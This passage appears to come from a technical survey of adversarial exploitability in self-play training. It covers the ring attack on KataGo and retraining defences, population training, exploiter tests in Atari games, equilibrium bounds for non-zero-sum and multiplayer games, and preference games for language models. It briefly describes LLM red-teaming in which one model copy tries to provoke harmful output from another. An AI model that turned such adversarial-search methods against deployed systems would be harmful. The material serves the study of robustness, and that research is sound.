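From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, this had worked against the original exploiter, which won none of its 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. After that, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still using a slightly different form of the ring attack.

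Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest and tested two other defences. Their main results, together with those of Wang and colleagues, are:

| Frozen program | Exploiter's training cost relative to the program's | Program's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, before retraining | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
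| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The original exploiter's training compute appears as 10% of KataGo's instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The percentages also include the compute used to train any earlier exploiter from which training started.

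An attacker who uses the same training method as the program's developers never needs more than 100% of the program's training compute to reach a 50% win rate. With that much compute, the attacker could reproduce the program, which would win half of its games against the original. Tseng and colleagues note that experiments can only provide upper bounds on the compute needed, since a more efficient attack might always exist.

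The exploiter that won 91% of games against the December 2023 network made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating the board prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attack differed from the ring attack, and retraining on ring positions had done nothing to prevent it. It worked less well against deeper search. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of both new attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained an exploiter that used a larger ring and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network.

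### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had started only a small share of its self-play games from prepared positions. Tseng and colleagues instead alternated for nine rounds between training an exploiter and training a KataGo network to resist it. In each round, 18% of the network's training games were against the latest exploiter and the rest were self-play. They stopped training the network when its win rate levelled off.

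By that measure, the defence succeeded in every round. With 256 visits per move, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against its current exploiter, and with enough search it also beat the exploiters from earlier rounds. But when Tseng and colleagues trained one more exploiter against the final network, that exploiter won 59% of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move and 42% when it used 65,536.

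They also trained an exploiter that had never played against any of the intermediate networks. It started from an early checkpoint of the original attack that did not yet use rings, but it learned to use them. With 5% of the compute used to train the final network, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did make the network harder to exploit when it searched more. An evaluator who trained only this exploiter and tested it only at 4,096 visits would have missed most of the remaining weakness.

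The defence also made the network a weaker Go player. The KataGo network it started from won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest developing attacks that take less computation to find, so that a network can train against many more of them.

One possible cause of the weakness was KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and may judge large groups badly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players when it searches 32,768 positions per move. The original exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against the transformer when the transformer searched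 512 positions per move. After further training, the exploiter won 78% of games when the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move.

Training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days, which is why the exploiter's relative compute is so high in the table. Most of the exploiter's 2,632 GPU-days had gone into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting it to the transformer took about 409, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. The experiment makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause of the weakness, but it doesn't show that transformers can be exploited with little compute.

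### Whether more self-play would have fixed KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested the ring attack on an older KataGo checkpoint that had trained on less than half as much data as the June 2022 network. The attack worked well there too, so more than doubling the self-play data had not removed the weakness. But the attack didn't transfer well to a much earlier checkpoint, and an attack trained against that checkpoint was ineffective against the later ones. Self-play therefore removed some weaknesses, while others persisted or appeared later.

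Between June 2022 and May 2024, the compute used to train KataGo rose from about 21,700 to 41,500 GPU-days, yet the May 2024 network still lost 75% of its games to a new exploiter. This was not a clean test of self-play, because the later training also included ring positions and a change of network design. But if self-play alone could remove the weakness at this scale, the added positions should only have helped.

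KataGo was also still getting stronger in ordinary games during this time, so waiting for a plateau would not have revealed the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes this weakness. Because both players have the same strength and judge positions the same way, neither gains much by creating a position that both misjudge, so training rarely corrects the error.

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about training on adversarial positions. Their exploiter needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate against the retrained KataGo than against the original, and they argue that with enough such training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical. The later experiments don't settle this, since attacks became harder in some cases but a new exploiter always succeeded at some level of search. Better play is possible, because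 even amateur human players can defend against the ring attack by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

### Training against a population

If the problem is that self-play provides too little variety, training against many different opponents should help. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this in two small games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching the first.

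Five victims per game trained through self-play for 25 million steps, and three exploiters then trained against each victim for up to 50 million. In Laser Tag, the average exploiter was ahead of its victim after fewer than 15 million steps, less than 60% of the victim's training. Results varied widely between victims, and some were hard to exploit. After 20 million steps, the exploiters' average results got worse, probably because their training was unstable. The decline doesn't show that the victims are safe, because an attacker can keep the best checkpoint.

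In Simple Push, the exploiters failed at first. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other symbols, which had no effect on the rules or the score. An optimal player would ignore these messages, but with 50 symbols to choose from, exploiters could use them to confuse their victims. When the exploiter played the role that knows the target, it earned almost twice as much as the self-play policy in that role.

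More self-play was unlikely to help in Simple Push. Training had already run for 25 million steps, 40 times the 625,000 used in earlier work on the game. Czempin and Gleave note that continuing self-play usually doesn't help once a policy has converged, although convergence doesn't make the policy robust.

The defenders trained a policy against a fixed number of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the policy, so using 80 opponents meant training 81 policies for 25 million steps each, about 2 billion steps in total. In Laser Tag, this defence almost doubled the number of steps that exploiters needed to get ahead. Each added opponent helped less as the population grew.

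With enough training, the average exploiter beat the population-trained policies, and its results against them kept improving while average results against the self-play victims declined. After 50 million steps, the self-play victims looked harder to exploit on average, although they had looked easier to exploit earlier in training. Which method appears safer therefore depends on when the evaluator stops training the exploiters and whether they keep the best ones.

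The defence needed far fewer opponents in Simple Push. When the victim trained against two opponents, exploiters needed at least as many training steps to beat it as the victim had trained for, and larger populations gave no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference to the number of distinct strategies that each game allows. For a complex game, nobody knows in advance how many opponents would be enough.

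### Exploiter tests in video games

Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, compared training methods on five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game. Their method, Nash-DQN, estimates the value of every combination of the two players' actions. At each step it solves the resulting small zero-sum game and plays the equilibrium. They also tested the population method PSRO and a self-play baseline that alternates between the players, training each as a best response to the other.

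They trained every method for 50,000 games with five random seeds. They then trained exploiters from scratch against the frozen policies, usually for 10,000 games. All six games are symmetric, so an exploiter with a positive average score has found a weakness. The exploiters' best smoothed scores in five of the games were:

| Game | Against self-play | Against PSRO | Against Nash-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
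| Boxing | 68.89 | 85.20 | −74.57 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.02 | −1.72 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 3.48 | −0.35 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.71 | 1.03 |
| Slime Volley | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.20 |

In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced a policy that stayed in a corner and avoided its opponent. This works against opponents that never learn to find it there, but the exploiter learned to reach the corner and then won by a large margin.

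The negative scores are weaker evidence than they appear. In a symmetric game, a copy of the frozen policy would score 0 on average, so the Boxing exploiter that lost by 74.57 points was far from a best response. Ding and colleagues checked their exploiter in two tiny games with known equilibria, where it came within 0.1 points of the best possible result, but a best response is much harder to find in Boxing.

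The table also favours every method somewhat, because it lists the least exploited model for each. A fair estimate would test the selected model again with new exploiters. Ding and colleagues did train some exploiters five times as long, and their own methods' policies remained hard to exploit in four of the five games they retested, all except Double Dunk, in which each player controls a team of two. They also report that Nash-DQN is unexploited in five of the six games, but its score in Slime Volley is slightly positive, so the count should be four.

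Every method stopped after 50,000 games, so these results compare methods at a fixed budget and don't show which would have improved with more training. There is no general reason to expect steady progress from the self-play baseline, because alternating best responses can cycle indefinitely. *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding's 2026 thesis, includes the Atari work and extends the exploitability tests to fighting games.

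### One exploiter against six copies

Gray and colleagues' exploiter tests in Diplomacy must be interpreted differently, because the game has seven players. The exploiter takes one seat, and copies of the frozen policy take the other six. If the players divide a fixed total of points, an equal share is one seventh, or about 14%. An exploiter that starts as a copy of the policy therefore scores about 14% at first, averaged over the seats. If its average score rises above that and stays there, seven copies of the policy are not in equilibrium.

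In Go, the exploiter's single opponent loses whatever the exploiter gains, but here six copies of the policy split the loss. Suppose an exploiter raises its share from 14.3% to 30%. The six copies then share the remaining 70%, so each averages 11.7%, a loss of 2.6 percentage points. A single copy playing against six strangers could lose much more, especially if they work together.

If even a perfect exploiter gained nothing, no single player could profit by deviating while the other six kept using the frozen policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, that would also guarantee the policy a minimum score against any opponent. More self-play could bring the policy closer to such an equilibrium in the seven-player game, but it could not guarantee a score against six arbitrary opponents.

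## What is lost when rewards do not sum to zero

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can lower a policy's reward only by raising its own. So if no opponent can gain much by changing its policy, none can do much harm. When rewards do not sum to a constant, an opponent may be able to do a lot of harm while gaining nothing, or even while lowering its own reward.

Let u₁(μ, ν) and u₂(μ, ν) be the two players' payoffs. The duality gap is still the sum of what each player could gain by changing policy alone:

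gap(μ, ν) = [max_μ′ u₁(μ′, ν) − u₁(μ, ν)] + [max_ν′ u₂(μ, ν′) − u₂(μ, ν)]

As Goktas and Greenwald note, it is still zero exactly when the two policies form an equilibrium. What the first player can secure against any opponent is a separate quantity:

v₁ = max_μ min_ν u₁(μ, ν)

DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, call v₁ the security value. They call a learning algorithm safe if its average reward is at least v₁ − ε against any opponent, and they list safety separately from convergence to equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium policy always secures v₁. Two small games show that this can fail when rewards do not sum to zero.

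### Two equilibria that guarantee nothing

Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each chooses left or right. Both get 1 point if they choose the same side and 0 if they collide. One self-play run might learn to always drive on the left, and another to always drive on the right. Each run ends with a duality gap of 0 and the highest possible score, but when a driver from one run meets a driver from the other, both get 0. A driver who flips a coin averages 0.5 points against anyone, so v₁ is 0.5, but the policy from either run guarantees only 0, even though it is part of an exact equilibrium.

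*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses the same payoffs to show why equilibrium policies can fail against new partners. It also mentions DORA, a self-play agent for Diplomacy that did well against copies of itself but badly against agents that played like humans.

The driving game needs two runs that settle on different conventions. The next game has only one equilibrium, so every successful run finds the same policy. The first player can leave their property open or guard it, and the second player can leave it alone or burn it. Burning open property destroys 10 points and costs the second player 1. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second player's:

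| | Leave alone | Burn |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 10, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Guarded | 8, 0 | 8, −1 |

The second player always loses a point by burning, so a self-interested opponent never does it. The first player's best response is to leave the property open, and the duality gap is 0. But this equilibrium policy guarantees the first player 0 points, while guarding guarantees 8. The policy is safe only while the opponent cares about the payoffs in the table. An opponent who wants the first player to fail, or who makes mistakes, may burn anyway.

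If engineers need a guarantee in such a game, they can train against an opponent who receives −u₁ instead of u₂. This turns training into a zero-sum game with value v₁, so all the earlier results apply. In *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen (2023) describes policies designed for hostile opponents as robust but probably suboptimal. In the two examples, this training would produce the driver who flips a coin and the owner who always guards. With cooperative partners, the driver averages 0.5 instead of 1, and the owner averages 8 instead of 10.

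When the same players meet many times, a policy can also start by playing the equilibrium and abandon it if rewards fall too low. DiGiovanni and Zell describe an algorithm called CMLeS that switches to the policy securing v₁ whenever its rewards drop below v₁ − ε. An owner who leaves the property open until the first fire and guards it afterwards loses at most 8 points in total compared with always guarding, or 0.008 points per round over a thousand rounds. This approach is of little use if a single loss is unacceptable.

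### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Without a constant sum, low regret only brings the players' joint history close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. To make this precise, let P be the distribution over pairs of strategies that the players used during training, where x is the first player's strategy and y the second's. P is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would have gained from a single fixed strategy. For the first player, this means

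E_P[u₁(x, y)] ≥ E_P[u₁(x′, y)] for every strategy x′

The amount by which this condition fails is the player's average regret, which is why low regret is enough.

A traffic light is designed to create this kind of coordination by signaling one driver to go and the other to stop. MacQueen and Wright point out that coordination can also arise in self-play, because the learners react to the same history. A new opponent doesn't share that history, so only the policy's own action frequencies carry over to play against that opponent.

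MacQueen and Wright give an example in which removing the coordination destroys the equilibrium:

| | Second player chooses a | Second player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses a | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| First player chooses b | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the learners alternate between both choosing a and both choosing b. Each averages 0.5. If the first player always chose a instead, they would average 0, and if they always chose b, −0.5. The same holds for the second player with the letters swapped, so neither has any regret. Each player's average policy chooses a and b equally often. If the players follow these average policies independently, they mismatch in half of the games and average −0.25 each. The first player could gain 0.25 by always choosing a, and the second could gain the same by always choosing b, so the duality gap is 0.5 even though neither player had any regret during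 learning.

The average policy can even be worse than a simple alternative against every opponent. Suppose the drivers alternate between both driving on the left and both driving on the right, and each could also take a train for a certain 0.75 points. They score 1 point in every round, so neither regrets skipping the train. But the average policy drives on a random side and earns only 0.5 points on average against any opponent, so the train is always better. Gibson (2013) constructs a sequence of play with the same property in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*.

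Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) notes that in these games, a coarse correlated ε-equilibrium is still an ε-equilibrium after the correlation is removed. This is why the earlier sections could use the average policies whether or not the learners had coordinated.

In other games, the average policy may also depend on when training stops. MacQueen ran regret matching on a modified version of the Shapley game, in which each player has three moves. The frequencies of the pairs of moves kept cycling, and the cycles grew exponentially longer. Each player's regret, the most they could have gained from a fixed strategy, kept falling. A stopping rule based on regret would therefore eventually be satisfied, but the average policy would depend on where in the cycle this happened.

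Gibson does prove that the current policy eventually avoids some bad strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative earns more against every opponent. In games where each player makes a single choice, the current policy in regret matching stops using such strategies after finitely many iterations, given a suitable rule for when no action has positive regret. It also drops strategies that become dominated once the other players have dropped theirs. For CFR in games with several moves, he proves a similar result under further conditions. These results don't extend to the average of the current policies, as the train example shows.

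Gibson therefore recommends keeping the current policy in games with more than two players, which also halves the memory CFR needs. In three-player Texas hold'em, this version took a quarter of the time ordinary CFR took to match the quality of his program that had won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. These match results show that CFR can work well without a guarantee.

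### Why no general iteration count is likely

A better learning algorithm is unlikely to reach an equilibrium efficiently in every game. Goktas and Greenwald note that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a large class of fixed-point problems. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm exists for this class. This is a worst-case result, and Goktas and Greenwald list several types of game that have efficient methods, including two-player zero-sum games and potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to change strategy.

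Approximate equilibria are hard to compute too. For two players with n strategies each, the best general bound that *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) gives is a running time of

n^O(log n / ε²)

The exponent grows with the number of strategies, n. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, multiplicative weights needs a number of iterations proportional to log n / ε², each taking at most about n² operations. The same survey describes an intermediate case, in which each column of the table of summed payoffs u₁ + u₂ has only a few non-zero entries. A bound on the number of non-zero entries per column then replaces n inside the logarithm, so the running time is polynomial in n for a fixed ε.

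Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. In games where exact best responses are feasible, engineers can still freeze both policies and measure the duality gap. But they have no general formula for predicting when the gap will become small, and large losses may still be possible when it is.

### A bound for rewards that almost sum to a constant

If the sum of the two payoffs varies only a little, most of the zero-sum guarantee survives. Write s(μ, ν) = u₁(μ, ν) + u₂(μ, ν), and suppose that the largest and smallest possible values of s differ by at most Δ. Let (μ, ν) be an ε-equilibrium. Then, for every opponent ν′,

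u₁(μ, ν′) ≥ v₁ − 2ε − Δ

The proof has three steps:

1. The second player can gain at most ε by switching to ν′, so u₂(μ, ν′) ≤ u₂(μ, ν) + ε.
2. The first player's payoff is the sum minus the second player's payoff. The sum falls by at most Δ, so u₁(μ, ν′) ≥ u₁(μ, ν) − ε − Δ.
3. The first player can gain at most ε by changing policy, and their best response to ν earns at least v₁. Therefore u₁(μ, ν) ≥ v₁ − ε.

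Combining the last two inequalities gives the result. The two ε terms are the two players' possible gains, so a measured duality gap can replace 2ε. Step 2 alone limits how far the payoff can fall below the self-play score.

For example, suppose that the sum of the rewards varies by at most Δ = 0.05 and neither player can gain more than 0.01. The policy then secures at least v₁ − 0.07. If engineers want to lose no more than 0.05 relative to v₁, further training can't guarantee this through the bound, because Δ alone accounts for the full 0.05. They would have to change the rewards or measure the policy's worst-case payoff directly.

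In debate training, small length and format penalties add at most their combined range to Δ. In task-setting self-play, where both models may be rewarded for the same outcome, Δ can be as large as the rewards, so the bound may be vacuous.

The bound is also uninformative in the two games above. In the driving game, the sum is 2 or 0, so the bound guarantees only 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 points, although no driver can score below 0. In the burning game, the sum ranges from −1 to 10, and the bound gives 8 − 11 = −3, compared with a true worst case of 0. But no better bound is possible using only ε and Δ. If burning carried no penalty and guarding earned 10 points, it would still be an equilibrium for the first player to leave the property open and the second not to burn it. Both v₁ and Δ would be 10, and an opponent could reduce the first player's payoff to exactly v₁ − Δ = 0.

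Engineers often know Δ from the reward design, for example because they capped a penalty at 0.1 per player. If they estimate it from training games instead, the estimate may be too low, since a new opponent could produce a sum that never occurred in training. But the proof only compares sums that involve the frozen policy μ, so it is enough to bound how far the sum can fall when only the opponent changes.

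Gibson proves a related theorem for regret minimisation. If u₁ + u₂ always lies between −δ and δ, and both players' average regrets are at most ε, the average policies form a 2(ε + δ)-equilibrium. Inserting this into the bound above would count the variation several times. Adding the two regrets directly gives a better result. Since the players' payoffs no longer cancel, the average sum s̄ during training remains:

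max_μ u₁(μ, ν̄) + max_ν u₂(μ̄, ν) − s̄ ≤ 2ε

The first term is at least v₁, so no opponent earns more than s̄ − v₁ + 2ε against μ̄. The payoffs sum to at least s̄ − Δ, so μ̄ secures at least v₁ − 2ε − Δ. Running self-play for the number of iterations given by a regret bound can therefore still guarantee a minimum payoff if Δ is small.

Gibson's theorem was partly meant to explain "tilted" poker programs. Their designers changed the payoffs to encourage more aggressive play, so the payoffs no longer summed to zero. Some of these programs beat top professionals at two-player limit hold'em. Any guarantee from the theorem applies to the changed payoffs. To get a guarantee in chips, one must subtract the largest amount by which the changed payoff can exceed the real one.

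### Penalties that depend only on a player's own policy

Some penalties make the sum vary a lot but leave the players' incentives the same as in a zero-sum game. Let z(μ, ν) be the first player's payoff in a zero-sum game, and suppose that training subtracts a penalty from each player that depends only on that player's own policy:

u₁(μ, ν) = z(μ, ν) − c₁(μ)

u₂(μ, ν) = −z(μ, ν) − c₂(ν)

The first player can't influence c₂(ν), so adding it to their payoff doesn't change which policies are best for them. For the same reason, adding c₁(μ) to the second player's payoff doesn't change that player's choices. The players therefore behave as if they were playing a zero-sum game in which the first player receives

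w(μ, ν) = z(μ, ν) − c₁(μ) + c₂(ν)

and the second receives −w(μ, ν). Each player's possible gain from changing policy is identical in the two games, and so is the duality gap. If the penalties are convex, meaning that the penalty for a mixture of policies is never more than the average of their separate penalties, the game also has a value w*. The regret bounds then still apply to the average policies, as long as the regrets include the penalties.

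But a small gap now guarantees the penalised payoff w. If μ has exploitability ε in the penalised game, then w(μ, ν′) ≥ w* − ε for every opponent ν′. Solving for the real payoff gives

z(μ, ν′) ≥ w* − ε + c₁(μ) − c₂(ν′)

The guarantee is weaker against opponents that would have been penalised more in training. In deployment, those opponents may not be penalised at all.

Suppose that in a version of the burning game, the opponent receives the negative of the owner's reward, but training also deducts 11 points from the opponent for burning. When the property is open, burning it transfers 10 points from the owner to the opponent, but the penalty leaves the opponent 1 point worse off. The opponent therefore never burns it during training, and the owner learns to leave the property open. After deployment, nobody deducts the 11 points, so an entirely self-interested opponent burns the property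 to gain 10, even though the duality gap of the training game was 0.

MacQueen gives an abstract example of two games with the same incentives and the same equilibrium, only one of which is zero-sum. In the other, the row player can still lose an amount c compared with their equilibrium payoff. He also shows that such a game, unlike a two-player zero-sum game, can have equilibria with different values.

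### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

Engineers often penalise a language model during training for drifting from a reference model ρ, usually an earlier version of the same model. A common penalty is τ KL(μ, ρ), which uses the same divergence as the regularised methods. The penalty is convex and depends only on the player's own policy, so the separable result applies.

Suppose that two copies of a model write replies to a prompt and a judge picks the better one. Let z(μ, ν) be the probability that the judge picks the first reply, minus a half. The penalised game is symmetric, so w* = 0 and

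z(μ, ν′) ≥ τ KL(μ, ρ) − τ KL(ν′, ρ) − ε

Take τ = 0.01, a trained policy with a divergence of 10 from the reference model, and ε = 0. The guaranteed win rate depends on how far the opponent has drifted:

| Opponent's divergence from the reference model | Guaranteed win rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 60 or more | 0% |

Ordinary text can have a divergence of 60. Suppose an opponent always gives the same 120-token reply, and the reference model would choose each token with probability 0.6. The opponent's divergence is 120 × ln(1/0.6), or about 61, so training to an exact equilibrium provides no guarantee against this opponent. The opponent won't necessarily win, since the judge may dislike the reply, but the duality gap of the penalised game doesn't rule out a win.

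The guarantee is still useful if the opponent's divergence is limited. If every opponent's divergence is at most B, the trained policy loses at most τ(B − KL(μ, ρ)) + ε relative to an even score. An internal opponent trained with the same penalty might stay within this limit, but a human user or an attacker who searches for unusual text usually won't.

Lowering τ strengthens the guarantee against opponents who drift far but removes some of the damping that helps training converge. Another option is to keep the penalty during training and drop it when testing the frozen policy. An exploiter that receives only −z can use any reply that helps it win. Since z is the payoff of a zero-sum game, the exploiter's results give a lower bound on exploitability in the usual sense. If evaluators keep the exploiter's penalty, they may miss weaknesses that the penalty hid during training.

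### Zero-sum games with more than two players

Zero-sum games with three or more players can have the same problems as games whose rewards do not sum to zero. MacQueen shows this with a dummy player who has only one strategy and receives the negative of everyone else's total payoff. Adding a dummy to the driving game makes it zero-sum, because the dummy loses 2 points whenever the drivers choose the same side. The drivers' choices and payoffs are unchanged, so drivers from different self-play runs still collide.

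*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies language-model alignment games with varying numbers of players. Its two-player game is constant-sum, so self-play can learn an equilibrium efficiently. For the games with more players, according to the paper, no general theorem shows that no-regret self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

MacQueen and Wright identify a class of multiplayer games in which self-play still provides a guarantee. They start from polymatrix games, in which every pair of players plays a separate two-player game. Each player chooses one strategy, uses it in all their games and receives the sum of the payoffs. If the payoffs of all players add up to a constant, removing the correlation from a coarse correlated equilibrium leaves a Nash equilibrium. With n players, removing it from an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium leaves an nε-Nash equilibrium.

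Even this Nash equilibrium may not be safe. In MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense, a defender can relax or defend, and each of two attackers can attack the defender or the other attacker. An attacker who attacks the defender wins β points if the defender relaxes, but loses β to the other attacker if the other attacks the first. In one equilibrium, the defender relaxes and the attackers attack each other, because an attacker who alone switched to attacking the defender would win β and lose β. But if both attackers switch, each gains β and the defender loses 2β.

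Subgame stability is the extra condition that rules this out. A polymatrix game is subgame stable with error γ if, in every equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than γ in any two-player game by changing strategy there. In the equilibrium of Offense-Defense just described, each attacker could gain β in their game with the defender, so γ is at least β.

MacQueen and Wright measure safety by vulnerability, which is how far a player's payoff can fall below its self-play level when the other players change their policies:

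Vulᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s) − min u_i(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ)

Here s contains every player's policy after removing the correlation, and the minimum is over all policies s′₋ᵢ that the other players could play independently of each other. In a constant-sum polymatrix game that is subgame stable with error γ, vulnerability is at most (n − 1)γ. Each opponent affects player i only through the two-player game between them, so player i's worst case is the sum of the worst cases in those games. Each of those games is constant-sum, so an opponent who can gain at most γ can take at most γ from player i. In the Offense-Defense equilibrium, γ = β, so the bound is 2β, which is exactly what the defender can lose.

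Few real games have this form exactly. Suppose that every player's payoff stays within δ of their payoff in some constant-sum polymatrix game. If all 2nδ-equilibria of that game are stable with error γ, the bound becomes

Vulᵢ(s) ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

This assumes that self-play has reached an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, so a run that stops earlier needs an extra allowance for its remaining regret. For small games, linear programs can find the smallest δ, and also the smallest γ if the game is exactly polymatrix. These programs grow with the number of complete strategies, so they are impractical for large games with many moves.

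### Testing the polymatrix bound on poker and Hanabi

A game may come closer to polymatrix form if the players avoid obviously bad moves. MacQueen and Wright therefore prove a second version of the bound, which covers only opponents whose policies also come from self-play. It requires δ and γ to be small for those policies rather than for all policies.

They tested this version on three-player Leduc hold'em. They ran CFR+ 900 times from slightly different random starting points, for 1,000 iterations each, and divided the results into 30 groups. For each group, a program searched for a constant-sum polymatrix game that matched the payoffs between the policies and was as stable as possible. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which limits vulnerability to about 0.026. Within the groups, the limit was 1.9 to 3.1 times the largest loss that occurred. In three-player Kuhn poker, MacQueen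 found lower averages of 0.0037 for δ and 0.00015 for γ.

These tests provide little evidence about a determined attacker. The opponents came from the same algorithm and differed only in their starting points. In Leduc hold'em, the group with the most varied policies also had the highest vulnerability. MacQueen and Wright did not train an exploiter, or a pair of exploiters, against the frozen policies. Playing every combination of the 30 policies in a group directly gives the largest loss among them, so the bound is most informative if future opponents resemble those policies.

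The experiments also produced better equilibria than expected. In three-player Leduc hold'em, no player could gain more than 0.013 by deviating from any of the CFR+ results. Ordinary CFR reached 0.017 after 10,000 iterations, compared with 0.130 after 100 million in earlier work. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play does well in multiplayer Texas hold'em because good players stay in a part of the game that is close to a stable polymatrix game. They could not check this because the full game is too large.

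A tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, provides a contrast. One player sees which of two hands has been dealt and sends one of two signals. Everyone scores 1 point if the other two players both choose the matching action, and 0 otherwise. Across 30 runs of CFR, players learned one meaning for the signals in some runs and the opposite meaning in others. When players from incompatible runs played together, the vulnerability was about 1, the most a player can score. The closest polymatrix game that the program found gave every player 0.5 points regardless of their actions. This gives γ close to 0 and δ = 0.5, so the bound correctly allows a loss of 1.

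## Language models trained against themselves: preferences, red-teaming and task-setting

Besides debate, engineers mostly train language models against themselves in three ways. In preference training, two copies of a model answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. In red-teaming, one copy tries to provoke another into a harmful response. In task-setting, one copy writes problems for another to solve. Exploitability has a clear meaning for the first two, but usually not for task-setting.

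### Preference games

Standard preference training fits a reward model that gives each answer a single score, which, like Elo ratings, assumes that preferences are transitive. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) studies an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which treats alignment as a zero-sum game and looks for its equilibrium. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) belongs to the same family. Both players are copies of the model in training, and each answers the same prompt. A player's payoff is the probability that annotators, or a judge model trained to imitate them, prefer its answer.

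The two probabilities add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. It is also symmetric, so its value is 1/2. (A judge that favours whichever answer it reads first breaks this, unless it sees both orders and the results are averaged.) A policy's exploitability is the best win rate that any opponent can achieve against it, minus one half:

e(π) = max_π′ P(π′ beats π) − 1/2

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the duality gap, which in a symmetric game is twice the amount by which the win rate of the policy's strongest opponent exceeds 50%. A policy with a gap of 0.1 can therefore lose 55% of comparisons to that opponent.

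Suppose annotators compare three answers to a prompt, and 40% rank them A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%.

| Policy | Best opponent's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% (by answering C) | 0.1 |
| Always B | 70% (by answering A) | 0.2 |
| Always C | 70% (by answering B) | 0.2 |
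| Each answer a third of the time | 53.3% (by answering A) | 0.033 |
| A 40%, B 20%, C 40% | 50% | 0 |

A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank A first, because A wins 55% of its comparisons on average. Training a policy against that reward model leads it to always answer A. If each new version is instead trained as a best response to the latest one, the policy cycles from A to C to B and back to A, and each version beats the one before it in at least 60% of comparisons.

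Language models can play the equilibrium mixture because they sample their answers. But if engineers deploy the model to give only its most likely answer, it will always answer A or always answer C, and its exploitability will rise to 0.1 or 0.2. Engineers should therefore test the policy with the same sampling settings they use in deployment.

### Convergence bounds for preferences

Multiplicative weights over 100 candidate answers needs up to 92,100 iterations for a gap of 0.01. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) gives a much smaller count for a self-play method that runs separately on each prompt. It samples N answers from a reference model, asks a preference model to compare them, and then plays the game on the resulting table. The number of iterations is

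T = ⌈(2 log N + 1/2) / (ε(x) C_uni(x))⌉

The product in the denominator limits the loss in going from the table to the real game on prompt x. If this product is 0.01 and N is 100, about 970 iterations are enough for a duality gap of the same order as 0.01. Further iterations reduce only the error on the table, so reducing the rest of the gap requires something else, such as a more accurate preference model. The result is a mixture of sampled answers to one prompt, and comparing every pair of 100 answers takes 4,950 queries.

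Chen and colleagues prove that the last policy of a run converges linearly under optimistic multiplicative weights, so the gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. In the example with three answers and a learning rate of 1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.4% per iteration once the policy is close, so reducing it tenfold takes about 570 iterations.

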